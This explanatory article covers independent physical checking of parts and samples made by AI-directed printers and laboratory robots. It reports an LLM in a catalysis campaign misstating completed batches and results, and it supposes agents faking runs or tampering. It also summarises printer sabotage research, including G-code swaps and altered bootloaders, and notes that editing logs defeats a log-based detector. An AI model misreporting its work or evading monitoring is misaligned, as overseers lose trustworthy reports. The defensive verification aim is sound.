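# Independent physical verification of what AI-directed fabrication and laboratory robots produce

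## How automated fabrication and laboratory work is done and recorded

Independent physical verification means measuring a manufactured part or laboratory sample with equipment that cannot be influenced by the system that made it. It is needed wherever a computer both directs the work and records it. Printers build parts from digital instructions, robots move liquids and powders between vessels, and in some laboratories an AI system now decides what the machines do next. The two main kinds of digital record are command logs, which list the instructions a machine received, and telemetry, which consists of readings the machine reports about itself, such as temperature or position. The person who has to accept or reject the product usually has many more of these records than outside measurements.

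### From design file to printed part

A 3D print begins as a design file, a geometric model drawn in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. A second program, the slicer, cuts the model into thin horizontal layers and plans the nozzle's path through each one. The slicer's output is G-code, a list of instructions for how the printer should move and how much material it should feed. For instance, the line `G1 X50 Y20 E1.2` is an instruction to move in a straight line to the point 50 mm along one axis and 20 mm along the other while feeding 1.2 mm of plastic filament (on a printer set to count each feed from zero).

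Firmware, the program inside the printer, turns those lines into electrical signals. *OffRAMPS* (Blocklove, Raz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common open-source arrangement. The firmware, Marlin, runs on a small controller board and sends each motor driver two signals, one for direction and one that pulses once per step. The driver, on another board, converts each pulse into current that turns the motor by a small fixed angle. A typical desktop motor makes 200 full steps per turn, the driver may divide each into 16, and a turn may pull 40 mm of belt. One millimetre of travel then takes 200 × 16 / 40 = 80 pulses, and a 50 mm move takes 4,000. Separate signals switch the heaters and fans.

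On this kind of printer, the driver board returns little more than readings from the endstops, which are switches at the ends of the axes, and the thermistors, which sense the temperature of the nozzle and the bed. The print head touches the endstops at the start of a job to find its zero point. After that, the firmware tracks its position by counting the pulses sent to the motors. The motion system is therefore open-loop, meaning that it sends commands without measuring whether the movement happened. The heaters are closed-loop, because the firmware compares the thermistor reading with the target and adjusts the power. Many industrial machines also close the loop on motion with sensors that measure the position of the axes directly, but these sensors do not measure how much plastic came out or how well the layers bonded.

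| Link in the chain | Component that leaves the record | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design | CAD program | Model file, sometimes with a revision history |
| Slicing | Slicer | G-code file, settings, predicted filament use and print time |
| Sending the job | Host computer or print server | Lines sent, with times and the firmware's acknowledgements |
| Interpreting G-code | Firmware | Calculated position and reported temperatures, if the host stores them |
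| Driving the motors | Motor drivers | Normally nothing |
| Moving and heating | Endstops and thermistors, through the firmware | Switch states and temperatures |
| Part | None | The object |

An acknowledgement in the host's log shows that the firmware accepted a line of G-code, not that the nozzle reached the commanded position. The row for the motor drivers is empty, and to see the pulses at all, Blocklove and colleagues had to build a circuit board that places a programmable chip between the controller and the drivers. The chip can record every pulse, but it can also change pulses so that the printer makes a different part from an unchanged G-code file. They used a modified hobbyist printer, the Prusa i3 MK3S+, but argue that all printers that melt and extrude filament need the same set of signals.

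### From protocol to database

In a laboratory, the corresponding chain runs from a protocol, through a robot and a measuring instrument, to analysis software and a database. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a laboratory into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and collects and manages the data. Some laboratories fit everything into one compact rig, while others, such as the A-Lab for solid-state synthesis, use separate stations with robots carrying samples between them.

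*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, describes in unusual detail how a campaign at the University of Liverpool was run and recorded. A large language model (LLM) proposed mixtures that might produce hydrogen under light. A small program converted each batch of 16 proposals into a plain-text file and placed it in a folder named "runqueue". The workflow system moved the file to "running" while a mobile robot carried vials between six stations, and to "completed" once a gas chromatograph had measured the hydrogen. The program then sent the results back to the optimisation software, along with a table of the amounts the stations had logged as dispensed.

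The liquid dispenser in that laboratory is a closed-loop pump, controlled by feedback from a scale. Across 912 experiments, including some designed by a human team, 99.6% of 4,526 liquid additions came within 0.125 mL of the requested amount, half the smallest step the experiment allowed. Powder dispensing was less reliable. Of 143 additions, 28% missed by 0.20 mg or more, a full step, so those vials arguably held a different recipe from the one requested. Closed-loop dispensing is better than recording only the command, because the log has both requested and measured amounts to compare. But the logged liquid amount presumably comes from the same scale that controls the pump, so if the scale drifted, the true dose would change without the two logged amounts differing.

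Later processing steps can lose information. The Liverpool model received only the area under each chromatograph peak. When hydrogen production rose high enough to saturate the detector, the peaks split, which a chemist could see in the trace but the areas did not show. After looking at the traces, the chemists cut the illumination time from 60 minutes to 15. An analysed value in a database can be several steps removed from what the instrument measured, which is a good reason to keep the raw files.

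Parts of the record may also be stored in different places. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at Toronto where the computer beside the instrument runs the manufacturer's software and a queue of approved jobs. Finished runs go to one database, which holds samples, raw files, measurements and analyses. A separate database stores the AI agent's conversations, its calls to software tools, its plans and a ledger of each well. To check both what the detector recorded and why the agent measured that well, a reviewer needs the raw file from the first database and the agent's records from the second.

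### Faults, errors by the directing AI, and tampering

A fault is an unintended failure of equipment, material or software, such as a worn belt, a blocked tip or a sensor knocked out of place. An error by the directing AI is a wrong instruction or interpretation, which can happen even when every machine is working properly. Tampering is a deliberate change to the process or the product by a person or software.

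*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign in which an AI error compounded an equipment fault. The agent was searching for a mixture of ethanol and a surfactant whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. A robotic platform called RAISE made the mixtures and photographed the droplets. Two measurements came back without a value because a backlight had shifted slightly and the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. The program that the agent had written for the campaign recorded every failed evaluation as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. Both unmeasured mixtures were therefore recorded as the worst possible, although they lay close to the best results up to then. An earlier 180°, for a mixture the platform could not make at all, had already pushed the next eight suggestions away from higher ethanol concentrations.

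The experimentalist found the backlight. When the agent reviewed the results, it found its own coding mistake and proposed treating failures as missing data. Neither discovery would have been easy from the stored angles alone. RAISE's interface checks that the recipe returned with a measurement matches the recipe sent, but this check only compares two messages and does not measure the liquid.

In Liverpool, the model mistakenly treated the entire mass of chloroplatinic acid in a stock solution as platinum, although platinum makes up a little under half of that compound. No malfunction caused this error. The robot could dispense exactly the requested volume, and the log could record it correctly, even though the model was working from the wrong platinum content.

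Inspecting a weak part may not show why it is weak, because a machine that feeds too little plastic makes the same part whether a gear has worn, an AI system chose a bad setting, or an intruder altered the firmware. The machine's records differ more between these causes. After a fault, the command log usually accurately records instructions that the machine failed to carry out. After an AI error, it may accurately record bad instructions. After tampering, any record the intruder could reach is suspect, including those meant to detect intruders. An AI system with access to the machines could itself tamper with them, and then the difference between error and tampering is intent, which measuring a part cannot determine.

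### What AI directs and what people still do

The Toronto agent in Liu and colleagues' study had a fairly narrow task. It proposed a screen of oxidants for making a dye, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared the 28 reactions, approved limits on the measurements and turned on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chose the order in which a liquid chromatograph–mass spectrometer measured the wells, interpreted the results and flagged two wells as possible failed sample transfers. It once worked for 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Software checks refused or deferred 12 of its requests. When the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, the interface did not allow this, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. A signed, auditable log ought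 to expose this kind of edit.

Möller and colleagues' agent set up the search, chose the reaction conditions and supervised the runs on a flow-chemistry platform called RoboChem-Flex. In a little over five days, it raised the best measured yield from 30.0% to 58.8% over 23 valid experiments. A campaign under human direction had reached 70.9% with 50 experiments. People still supplied the list of chemicals and stock concentrations, set and revised the goal, and handled the hardware. Before any chemistry could start, a technician on site also had to certify that the vials were in the positions the software would use. This check matters because every later command would still look correct if a vial had been swapped.

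Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, find much the same division of labour across the field. They grade systems as tools that carry out defined tasks, analysts that work within human-set limits, and scientists that form their own hypotheses. They review laboratory-validated discoveries by teams of AI agents, and in each case people ran all the physical experiments. They know of no verified case in which an agent made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. They regard verification, more than generating candidates, as the present bottleneck.

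These examples are all from science laboratories. In Blocklove and colleagues' printing experiments, an ordinary slicer wrote the G-code and no AI was involved. The same physical problem arises with AI-written G-code, because firmware runs a file the same way whether an engineer or an AI system produced it.

### Has an AI agent misreported a physical experiment?

An AI model can mistakenly misreport work that a robot has already done. Yeow and colleagues published a log of their model's errors, which includes several such false statements. In its summary for batch 9, the model wrote that the campaign had reached only batch 8 and that it had not yet tried small changes to two ingredients, although batch 8 had included those trials. After batch 15, it wrote that changing the amount of a surfactant by 0.25 mL made little difference to the results. The measurements showed that using 0.25 mL instead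 of 0.5 mL cut hydrogen production by almost half, and the model did not correct the error until batch 19. After batch 29, it mistook the best recipe for 60 minutes of light for the best recipe for 15 minutes, which spoiled the remaining batches of that run.

Yeow and colleagues attribute most of these lapses to a failing data-analysis tool and to the limited amount of text the model could consider at once. For the batch 15 statement, they suggest that the model may have invented a pattern without evidence. The laboratory's own data contradicted the model's account, so anyone who compared the two could catch the mistake. But Möller and colleagues, discussing the Liverpool campaign, note that only human inspection caught the errors.

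Nothing in the Liverpool log suggests intent to deceive. An agent that knowingly reported a run that never took place, or altered a results file to match its report, would be a different and harder case. None of the campaigns described here is an example of this, but that is weak reassurance because few agents have directed physical work for long.

### A batch of brackets and a plate of liquid

Two invented examples, with assumed values, will serve to make the choice of checks concrete.

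The first example is a batch of 200 identical brackets, printed in PLA, a common plastic. Suppose that an AI system designed the bracket and sent the jobs to a set of desktop printers. Each bracket should contain 40 cubic centimetres of PLA, which weighs about 50 g at a density of 1.24 grams per cubic centimetre. That takes about 16.6 m of 1.75 mm filament per bracket, or about 3.3 km for the whole batch, weighing just under 10 kg. The buyer receives the design file, the G-code, the temperature readings and 200 job logs, all ending in "complete". The 16.6 m in each log is the length that the printer commanded its feed motor to push, so the log would show the same figure even if the filament slipped.

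The other example is a plastic plate with 96 small wells in 8 rows and 12 columns. A liquid-handling robot should put 100 microlitres into each, 9.6 millilitres in all. If the liquid is water, each well should gain about 0.1 g. The robot has no scale or camera, and its log contains 96 entries of 100 microlitres, all marked as successful.

Both sets of records are complete and consistent, and they may be correct, but they come entirely from the machines and software that did the work. Before reading further into the logs, whoever has to sign for the brackets or the plate therefore needs to find out who or what, if anything, outside the system has observed the product.

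## Decide what the log can prove

Anyone who signs for the brackets accepts four separate claims: that the computer issued the right commands, that the printer carried them out, that each bracket has the shape, weight and material the design calls for, and that it will hold its load once bolted to a wall. Any of these can be true while the next is false, so the buyer has to work out which claim each record supports.

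| Claim | Evidence in the bracket records | Evidence in the plate records | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command was issued | G-code file and job logs | 96 log entries | Usually none, if the records are authentic |
| The machine carried it out | Temperature readings, but nothing on how much filament moved | None, as the robot has no scale or camera | Sensors that measure the action itself |
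| The product has the specified properties | None | None | Measurements of the brackets or the liquid |
| The product works in use | None | None | A load test, or a trial run of the assay with known samples |

Words such as "complete" make these claims easy to confuse. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines three replies that a laboratory device can give to a command. "Accepted" means that the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means that the command's completion condition has been met, and "failed" means that the device or its connection cannot finish the command. A "completed" reply is only as informative as the completion condition. The paper's example for a heater requires a stable temperature, which is a physical reading. On an open-loop printer, the condition may be only that the printer has reached the end of the file.

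A run can finish without making any product. In Möller and colleagues' campaign, the platform marked one flow-chemistry run as completed and successful, with a passing analysis and a yield of exactly zero. Either the reaction had made no product or the software had missed the product's peak in the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which identifies compounds by how their atoms respond to a magnetic field. When the operator prompted it, the AI agent opened the raw files. The instrument had measured fluorine with the intended 32 scans, and the spectrum had a strong signal elsewhere but only noise where the product should have appeared. The machine had probably carried out the run as instructed, and the reaction had failed to make the product.

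Command logs can also leave out settings that the machine fills in by default. Earlier in the same campaign, the agent's requests did not name an NMR protocol, so the platform would probably have used its default instead of the fluorine method that the chemistry needed. The operator noticed and corrected the problem.

### Hashes, signatures, append-only logs and attestation

Several cryptographic tools can make records harder to falsify. They mostly help show that a command was issued, and do much less to show what happened afterward.

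A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. Changing one digit in the G-code produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If the buyer hashes the G-code and gets the value the designer supplied, the two files are almost certainly identical. A match does not show that the design was sound or that the printer ran that file. The buyer needs to get the reference value from somewhere safe, because an intruder who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash stored beside it.

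To sign a file digitally, software hashes the file and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly that file. It does not show that the contents are true or that the key was not stolen. If a printer's controller automatically signs every job log, the log for a defective part will have a valid signature too. An old signed log can also be presented as a new one unless it includes something unique, such as a job number.

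Software can add entries to an append-only log but not change or remove earlier ones. A hash chain can make changes visible because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry 41, for example, is computed from its contents and the hash of entry 40, so changing entry 40 would break the link between them. Möller and colleagues use such a chain in RoBridge, the software that connects their agent to the flow-chemistry robot. Each entry records who acted, what they did, the time, and a hash of the robot's recorded state before and after.

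Someone who controls the computer that holds the chain can still alter it. They could change entry 40 and recompute every later hash so that the chain passes the check. They could also delete the last ten entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. To reveal such changes, the laboratory can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, who can later check that the chain still contains it. Even then, the chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so an entry that was false when written will also pass the check.

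Device attestation provides evidence about the software on a machine. In a typical design, the device hashes each program during startup and stores the results in a protected chip, which also holds a private key. A computer elsewhere sends the device a random number. The chip signs a reply containing that number and the stored hashes, so nobody can reuse an old reply. If the hashes match an approved version, that is good evidence that the device started with the approved firmware and not a version altered to print weaker parts.

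Attestation does not usually reveal software that an intruder changed after start-up, and it covers only the components that the device hashes. It would miss the circuit board that Blocklove and colleagues built, which changes pulses without altering the firmware. Some sensors can also sign their readings, but a signed reading from a misplaced temperature sensor is still wrong.

### A light bracket with valid records

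Suppose plastic dust has clogged the feed gear on one of the printers, so the filament slips for 8% of its commanded travel. The buyer checks the records for bracket 137. The hashes of the design file and the G-code match, the designer's signature is valid, and the log's hash chain is intact. The printer has attested that it started with the approved firmware. According to the job log, the printer fed 16.6 m of filament and finished normally.

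The computer commanded the printer to feed 16.6 m of filament, but the printer fed only about 15.3 m. The bracket therefore contains 36.8 cubic centimetres of plastic instead of 40, and weighs 45.6 g instead of 49.6 g. An inexpensive scale would show the missing 4 g. The cryptographic checks all gave the right answer, because nobody forged anything and the computer did issue the command.

The temperature readings would probably not have revealed the problem, because the printer's control loop keeps the nozzle at its target temperature whether or not the filament slips. The heater would use slightly less power during a slip, since less cold plastic reaches it. But by a rough estimate, heating the plastic for one bracket takes only about 1.5 watts over a three-hour print, and the slip would reduce that by little more than a tenth of a watt. A draught or a change in fan speed could easily hide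 that difference.

### Detecting tampering from a printer's logs

Some changes leave larger traces, and a detector might find them by comparing a printer's logs with those from normal prints. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy, 2026) tried this on two desktop printers, the Creality K1 Max and Ender 3. In both, a host computer receives the G-code and passes instructions to the electronics that drive the motors.

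Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker has root access to the host, meaning unrestricted control of its operating system. In the laboratory, they got this access by guessing passwords on printers they had set up with weak passwords and no limit on the rate of login attempts. They could then wait for a user to upload a G-code file and replace it with an altered one before printing began. In another version, they locked the file for 5 to 10 seconds so that nobody could print it during the swap. They could also let a print run for a few minutes and then change the instructions for the remaining layers. They note that most printer interfaces neither check the integrity of uploaded files nor keep their hashes. A hash check just before printing would catch a simple swap, but an intruder with root access could give the checking program the original file and send the altered one to the motors.

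They used this access to make five kinds of change:

- feeding too little plastic
- feeding too much plastic
- adding random movements
- altering the part's dimensions
- leaving a cavity inside the part by stopping the feed in chosen layers

Weighing the pieces would have easily revealed some of the changes. On the K1 Max, a normal test piece weighed 6.03 g, an underfed one 4.32 g and an overfed one 9.00 g. On the Ender 3, the weights were 5.80 g, 4.60 g and 8.54 g. The underfed pieces were therefore 21–28% too light, and the overfed ones almost 50% too heavy. Changes in size were harder to see. Hasan and colleagues say the naked eye cannot detect that a part has been scaled to 98% of its proper size, although calipers would show that a 50 mm edge was 1 mm short.

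The detector uses log readings such as print progress, temperatures, heater power, processor load and communication errors between the host and the printer's controllers. It does not weigh or measure the part. The software writes each set of readings as a line of text, which a small language model called MiniLM converts into 384 numbers. A second network reduces these to 128. A third, called an autoencoder, compresses the 128 numbers into 8 and then rebuilds the 128 from those 8. It was trained only on normal prints, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. The detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error between the original and rebuilt numbers exceeds 0.0019.

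Hasan and colleagues made corrupted copies of normal log lines, for example by changing the word "extruder" to "toolhead". They trained the second network to minimise 1 − cos(z, z′), where z and z′ are its outputs for the original and the corrupted line. This quantity gets smaller as the two outputs become more alike, so the training as written would seem to make the network respond to corrupted lines as it does to normal ones, which is odd for a detector.

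The system was trained on 98,720 samples from normal prints. In tests, it flagged 96.14% of samples from altered prints and 5.01% of normal samples, with an overall accuracy of 95.37%. These are good results for a detector trained without examples of attacks, but there are several reasons for caution.

Hasan and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal validation samples would fall below it. About 5% therefore had to be flagged, so the false alarm rate is not really a finding. The reported accuracy and precision fit a test set with twice as many normal samples as attack samples, but the validation set they list has nearly equal numbers (57,373 and 55,371), and they do not explain the difference.

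A buyer also needs a verdict on each part, but these results are for short stretches of log. If a print produced 60 independent samples and one alarm were enough to reject it, a good print would pass only about 5% of the time. Neighbouring samples are not independent, so the true figure would be different, but any practical system would still need a rule for combining the samples' results. Hasan and colleagues do not propose one. They also do not give separate results for each printer or kind of attack, so it is unclear how well the detector finds, for instance, a slightly shrunken part.

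A more basic problem is that the attacker controls the host, which keeps the logs. Someone with root access could delete entries, invent readings or substitute the log of an earlier normal print. The detector would then receive a normal log and raise no alarm. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that closed firmware may not provide suitable logs and that some attacks may barely affect the telemetry, but they do not consider an attacker who edits the logs. Their 96.14% therefore applies to an intruder who alters the G-code and leaves the log alone, even though the access they assume would let the intruder change both.

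The detector may also have responded partly to the intrusion rather than to the altered print. Copying files and running a fake control page could change the processor load or memory use, which are both among the readings they considered. If so, the detector might do worse when an AI system writes bad G-code and submits it in the ordinary way, because there would be no intrusion to detect.

Copying each log entry to a separate computer as soon as it is written would help, because the intruder could not change entries that had already left the host. But new entries would still come from the compromised host, so they could be false.

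### Logs designed for auditing

Laboratory software can be built from the start so that a reviewer can trace each action. Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger that records the AI system's proposal, the safety check's decision, the command's dispatch, the device's acknowledgement, the command's completion and any attempt to undo it. Every entry lists the earlier events that led to it. If a well received the wrong volume, a reviewer could see whether the AI had proposed that volume or the pump had reported an error.

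The ledger would also record two times for each event, one from the laboratory's computer and one from the device, along with any known difference between their clocks. This matters when several machines handle the same sample. If a balance's clock is 90 seconds slow, a weight taken just after a liquid transfer can appear to have been taken before it.

Most of this framework is still a plan. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control software, which stores commands, device events and the raw data sent to and from devices, stamped with the time they reached the computer. They have not yet trained the AI model or completed the hardware and safety tests. They also acknowledge that only the application enforces the log's append-only rule, so someone with privileged access to the database could still change it. They say the log needs stronger access controls and tamper-evident storage.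 Their planned benchmark sensibly checks whether dispensing worked by comparing the target mass with the measured mass of what the robot delivered, rather than by relying on the log.

RoBridge, the software in Möller and colleagues' campaign, already runs on a real robot. Its designers note that a remote caller "cannot see or touch the deck", the surface where the vials sit, so the agent can only propose a layout. A named technician edits the layout to match the vials in the machine and certifies it at the robot's own computer, using a PIN and a window that cannot be reached over the network.

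RoBridge then records the technician's name in its ledger with the names of those who requested the experiments. This helps because a person checks the setup before the robot carries out the agent's plan. But the technician is vouching for the layout, and can't tell the concentration of a clear liquid by looking at it. The certification also describes the deck at one moment. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the technician finished the setup on 23 July, the day before the experiments began, so the certification could not cover anything that changed in between.

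### Electronic-records rules

Drug manufacturers have kept computer records for decades, so the rules they follow are a useful comparison. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations governs electronic records that companies must keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), sets out the main requirements. Companies must validate their systems, limit access to authorised people, and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails in which changes do not hide earlier entries. Where appropriate, they must also check that steps happen in the permitted order and that instructions come from a valid source.

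All these controls concern the records and the people or equipment that create them. Section 11.10 does not require anyone to examine the product, so a company could meet every requirement, keep accurate and well-protected records, and still make a bad batch.

Separate rules on drug manufacturing cover the physical checks. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* requires companies to routinely calibrate, inspect or check automated equipment under a written program. For certain operations, such as weighing ingredients, one person must also check that the equipment "properly performed the operation". According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a second person must normally confirm the weight of each ingredient sent to manufacturing, but one person is enough if automated equipment does the weighing. § 211.68 does not specify whether that person must weigh the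 ingredient again, as an independent check would require, or may rely on the machine's own reading.

R&D World, a trade publication, reports that the FDA rule allowing one person to check automated work applies to manufacturing but not to laboratory records. Some commenters asked the FDA to extend the rule to laboratory data, but the agency declined.

The requirement closest to independent verification applies at the end of production. eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution* requires a laboratory determination that each batch meets its final specifications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), this determination must include the identity and strength of each active ingredient and must happen before release. The same edition prohibits the use of instruments that fail their own specifications. For ingredients, eCFR's *§ 211.84 Testing and approval or rejection of components,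 drug product containers* keeps each lot out of use until the company has sampled it.

These rules apply to drugs, so a buyer of ordinary plastic brackets could not rely on them. Even for drugs, a batch test in the manufacturer's own laboratory might use the same instruments or software as production. But the rules do separate checking the records from checking the product, which requires a laboratory.

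### Why good logs are still worth having

A well-kept log still shows who requested a job, which version of the file they sent and when the machine accepted it. With RoBridge's ledger, a reviewer can also separate what people requested from what the system did by itself, such as restarting a campaign after an error. If a sample turns out to be wrong, these records help the laboratory decide whether to look for a bad instruction, a bad setup or a broken machine.

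The buyer can also use the log to decide which parts to check next. Suppose eight printers each made 25 of the 200 brackets, and bracket 137 is too light. The log shows which printer made it, so the buyer can start with the other 24 brackets from that machine. With dates and spool numbers, the buyer could narrow the search further, perhaps to the brackets printed since the last one known to be good.

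The records' most important use in verification is to let the buyer predict what measurements of the product should show. A reading of 45.6 g reveals a problem only because the buyer can calculate from the design file and the density of PLA that it should be 49.6 g. Similarly, the plate robot's log has 96 entries of 100 microlitres, so the plate should gain about 9.6 g if the liquid is water. A log that contains only the word "complete" gives the buyer nothing to compare with a measurement. The buyer should therefore ask for logs with specific quantities, and for a signed copy before taking any measurements, so that the maker cannot later change the figures to match the results.

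## List the ways the product can differ from the record

A scale would have caught bracket 137, but a bracket with a hidden gap in its corner might need a different test. To choose measurements, the buyer can go through each step from the design file to the reported result. At each step, the buyer should ask what could change, what the records would then show and how the object would differ.

Much of the evidence comes from security researchers who made bad parts on purpose. Most of them used desktop printers and tested only a few parts, and none of the printing studies below involved an AI system.

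### The design file

If someone alters the design before slicing, all the later records can be accurate. The slicer produces G-code that matches the altered model, the printer follows it, and the log correctly records a normal print.

Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016), in *dr0wned*, demonstrated this with a desktop printer and a small drone. They used a phishing email to take control of the printer owner's computer and replaced the design for a spare propeller. The new version had small gaps inside the joint between the blades and the hub, which a simple visual inspection of the printed propeller did not reveal.

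On a test bench, a propeller printed from the original design ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes, while an altered one broke after about 10 seconds, at 10,457 revolutions per minute. The drone flew for more than five minutes with four normal propellers, but with one altered propeller it flew for 1 minute 43 seconds, until that propeller broke during the fourth rapid climb. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera. This was the only flight described with an altered propeller, so its duration is not a good estimate of how long such a propeller would last.

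In the version published a year later, Belikovetsky and colleagues (2017) call this accelerated fatigue, meaning the part works at first but wears out early. A short load test could therefore pass a bracket that would fail after a month on the wall.

The amount of missing material is also a poor predictor of lost strength. Before altering the design, the team had drilled holes in the same joint of a normal propeller, which still ran at full speed without breaking. They suggest that round holes can spread stress, while sharp internal corners concentrate it.

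Comparing the file's hash with the designer's would have revealed the swap, but not a weak joint in the designer's own file.

### Slicing and G-code

The same 3D model can produce a strong or a weak part, depending on the slicer settings. Printed plastic is usually weakest between layers, so a bracket printed standing up may snap under a load it would carry if printed lying flat. The two brackets could have the same shape and almost the same weight, but the layer lines on their surfaces would run in different directions. The slicer also sets the density of the infill, the lattice inside most printed parts. A sparser infill makes the part lighter and weaker.

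After a change at this level, the design file's hash still matches. The G-code's hash reveals the change only if the buyer has an original to compare it with. If an AI system did the slicing, there may be no other version, and the hash shows only that the printer received what the AI system produced. The buyer could slice the design separately and compare the predicted weight and build direction. Hasan and colleagues showed that an intruder on the host computer can also swap the G-code just before printing.

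Rais, Ahsan and Ahmed (2024), in *SOK*, compared how easily an attacker could work at different levels, including the slicing software and the firmware. They scored 48 attacks from 0 to 2 on each of two questions: whether the attacker could tell that the change would have the intended effect, and whether the means were available. They multiplied the two scores, averaged the products for each kind of attack and divided by 4, the highest possible product. Attacks that hide defects to make a part fail in use scored 0.89 through the slicing software and 0.56 through the firmware.

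These scores are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often such attacks happen. But the ranking is a little worrying for AI-directed fabrication, because a system that slices its own designs already has legitimate access to the level that Rais and colleagues rate as easiest for this purpose. It could make the same changes, by mistake or otherwise, without breaking into anything.

### Firmware

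A printer's controller also holds a smaller program, the bootloader, which installs the main firmware and starts it when the power comes on. Pearce, Yanamandra and colleagues (*FLAW3D*, 2021) altered the bootloader on two desktop printers ($599 and $2,499) so that it changed instructions as they arrived. They then printed standard test bars, five of each kind, and pulled them until they broke.

One change reduced the amount of plastic. The bars' weight and breaking load fell roughly in proportion, and the researchers consider this change easy to detect with a scale. The other change moved plastic around within the middle of the bar. These bars looked much like the normal ones and weighed within 1–2% of them, but all were weaker. The cheaper printer's bars lost more strength, probably because their infill was sparser. The largest loss of strength in the study was about 50%.

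A bracket changed in the second way might weigh between 48.6 and 50.6 g instead of 49.6 g. A buyer who weighed all 200 brackets would probably accept it.

The host's records would not help either, because the computer sent the right G-code and the firmware acknowledged every line. Reading the installed firmware back from the printer could also give a false result, because the programming tool reads it through the bootloader, and the altered bootloader could return the original values. Pearce and colleagues suggest reading the bootloader itself through the chip's programming hardware, which the bootloader cannot interfere with. They also note that the cheap controllers in these printers do not support secure start-up, so the attestation in the bracket 137 example would often be unavailable.

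Rais and colleagues classify firmware attacks by goal. The main categories are spying, denial of service and loss of integrity, with unauthorised printing as a separate category. A buyer is mostly concerned with loss of integrity, which Rais and colleagues divide into parts that do not fit and parts that fit but later cause damage.

The researchers tried nine attacks on an Ultimaker 2+, another desktop printer. To stop parts from fitting, they made a test block almost 1 mm too large in each direction, which calipers would show, and twisted a slot by 3° so that a shaft would not go in properly. They also left a cavity inside a test bar, which was visible during printing until later layers covered it.

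Their most useful test for a buyer compared six bars printed with the original firmware and six printed with firmware altered to put less plastic in one chosen region. They saw no difference in appearance or size, but the average breaking load fell from 498 to 419 newtons, or about 16%. Breaking loads also varied within each group, with standard deviations of 40 and 25 newtons. A bar that broke at 450 newtons could plausibly have come from either group, so a buyer who tested only one bar might not notice the change.

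### Wiring, motors and moving parts

Blocklove and colleagues built a circuit board that showed someone can change the signals after they leave the firmware. Ordinary faults at this level are probably far more common than tampering. On the printer described earlier, 80 pulses move the head by 1 mm. If the head catches on a curled edge and the motor fails to respond to 128 pulses, everything printed afterward is 1.6 mm out of place. The firmware still counts those pulses, so its calculated position looks normal.

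This fault usually leaves a visible step in the side of the part. Slipping filament makes the part lighter than it should be, sometimes with gaps between the lines of plastic. In the plate example, a blocked tip could leave a well short of liquid while the log still showed 100 microlitres.

### Raw material

A printer's log may record the material someone selected, but few desktop printers can check what is on the spool. Belikovetsky and colleagues printed their drone propellers in ABS, a tougher plastic than PLA. The PLA propellers they tried could not withstand the heat from the motors. A propeller printed from the wrong spool could therefore have the right shape and still fail.

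Weighing the brackets would reveal a simple mix-up of plastics. ABS has a density of about 1.04 grams per cubic centimetre, so a bracket printed in it would weigh 41.6 g instead of 49.6 g. Damp or degraded PLA is harder to detect because it weighs almost the same. Some materials also change after printing, so a good part can deteriorate in storage.

Even good filament varies in diameter. Rais and colleagues used PLA filament with a stated diameter of 2.85 mm, plus or minus 0.1 mm. At the thin end of that range, each metre contains about 7% less plastic. If the bracket filament varied by the same proportion, a printer in perfect condition could make a 46.2 g bracket, only slightly heavier than the 45.6 g one from the clogged machine. Most spools probably vary less than this, but the buyer should check the filament's tolerance before setting a weight limit.

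Operators of printers that use powder often reuse what is left over. Belikovetsky and colleagues explain that heat can change plastic particles or make powder clump. Operators sieve the used powder and mix it with new powder to limit the damage, but the printer's log may not record the mixture.

In a laboratory, the equivalent is a bottle with the wrong contents or concentration. If the dye stock for the 96 wells is at half strength, the robot can dispense exactly 100 microlitres into every well and still deliver only half the intended dye. The plate will gain very nearly the right weight, so only measuring the dye will show the error.

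### Sensor feedback

A closed-loop machine corrects itself using its own measurements, so a false measurement can make it "correct" a good process into a bad one.

In powder bed fusion, for example, a metal printer spreads a thin layer of powder, melts the required areas with a laser and repeats. An infrared camera can record the heat in each layer. In *How to ensure bad quality in metal additive manufacturing*, Slaughter, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2017) examined systems in which the camera only collects quality data and experimental ones in which its readings also control the process. They argue that an attacker who compromises such a system can use it to sabotage parts, and they confirmed some of the manipulations by experiment. Pearce and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe the resulting temperature changes as a reliable way to cause defects.

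Suppose the camera system reports the metal as 100 degrees hotter than it is. The controller reduces the laser power until the reported temperature reaches the target, which leaves the real temperature 100 degrees too low. Some of the powder may not melt fully, so the part could contain small pores, but the log shows the temperature on target throughout. A more precise controller would not help, because it would only hold the metal more steadily at the wrong temperature.

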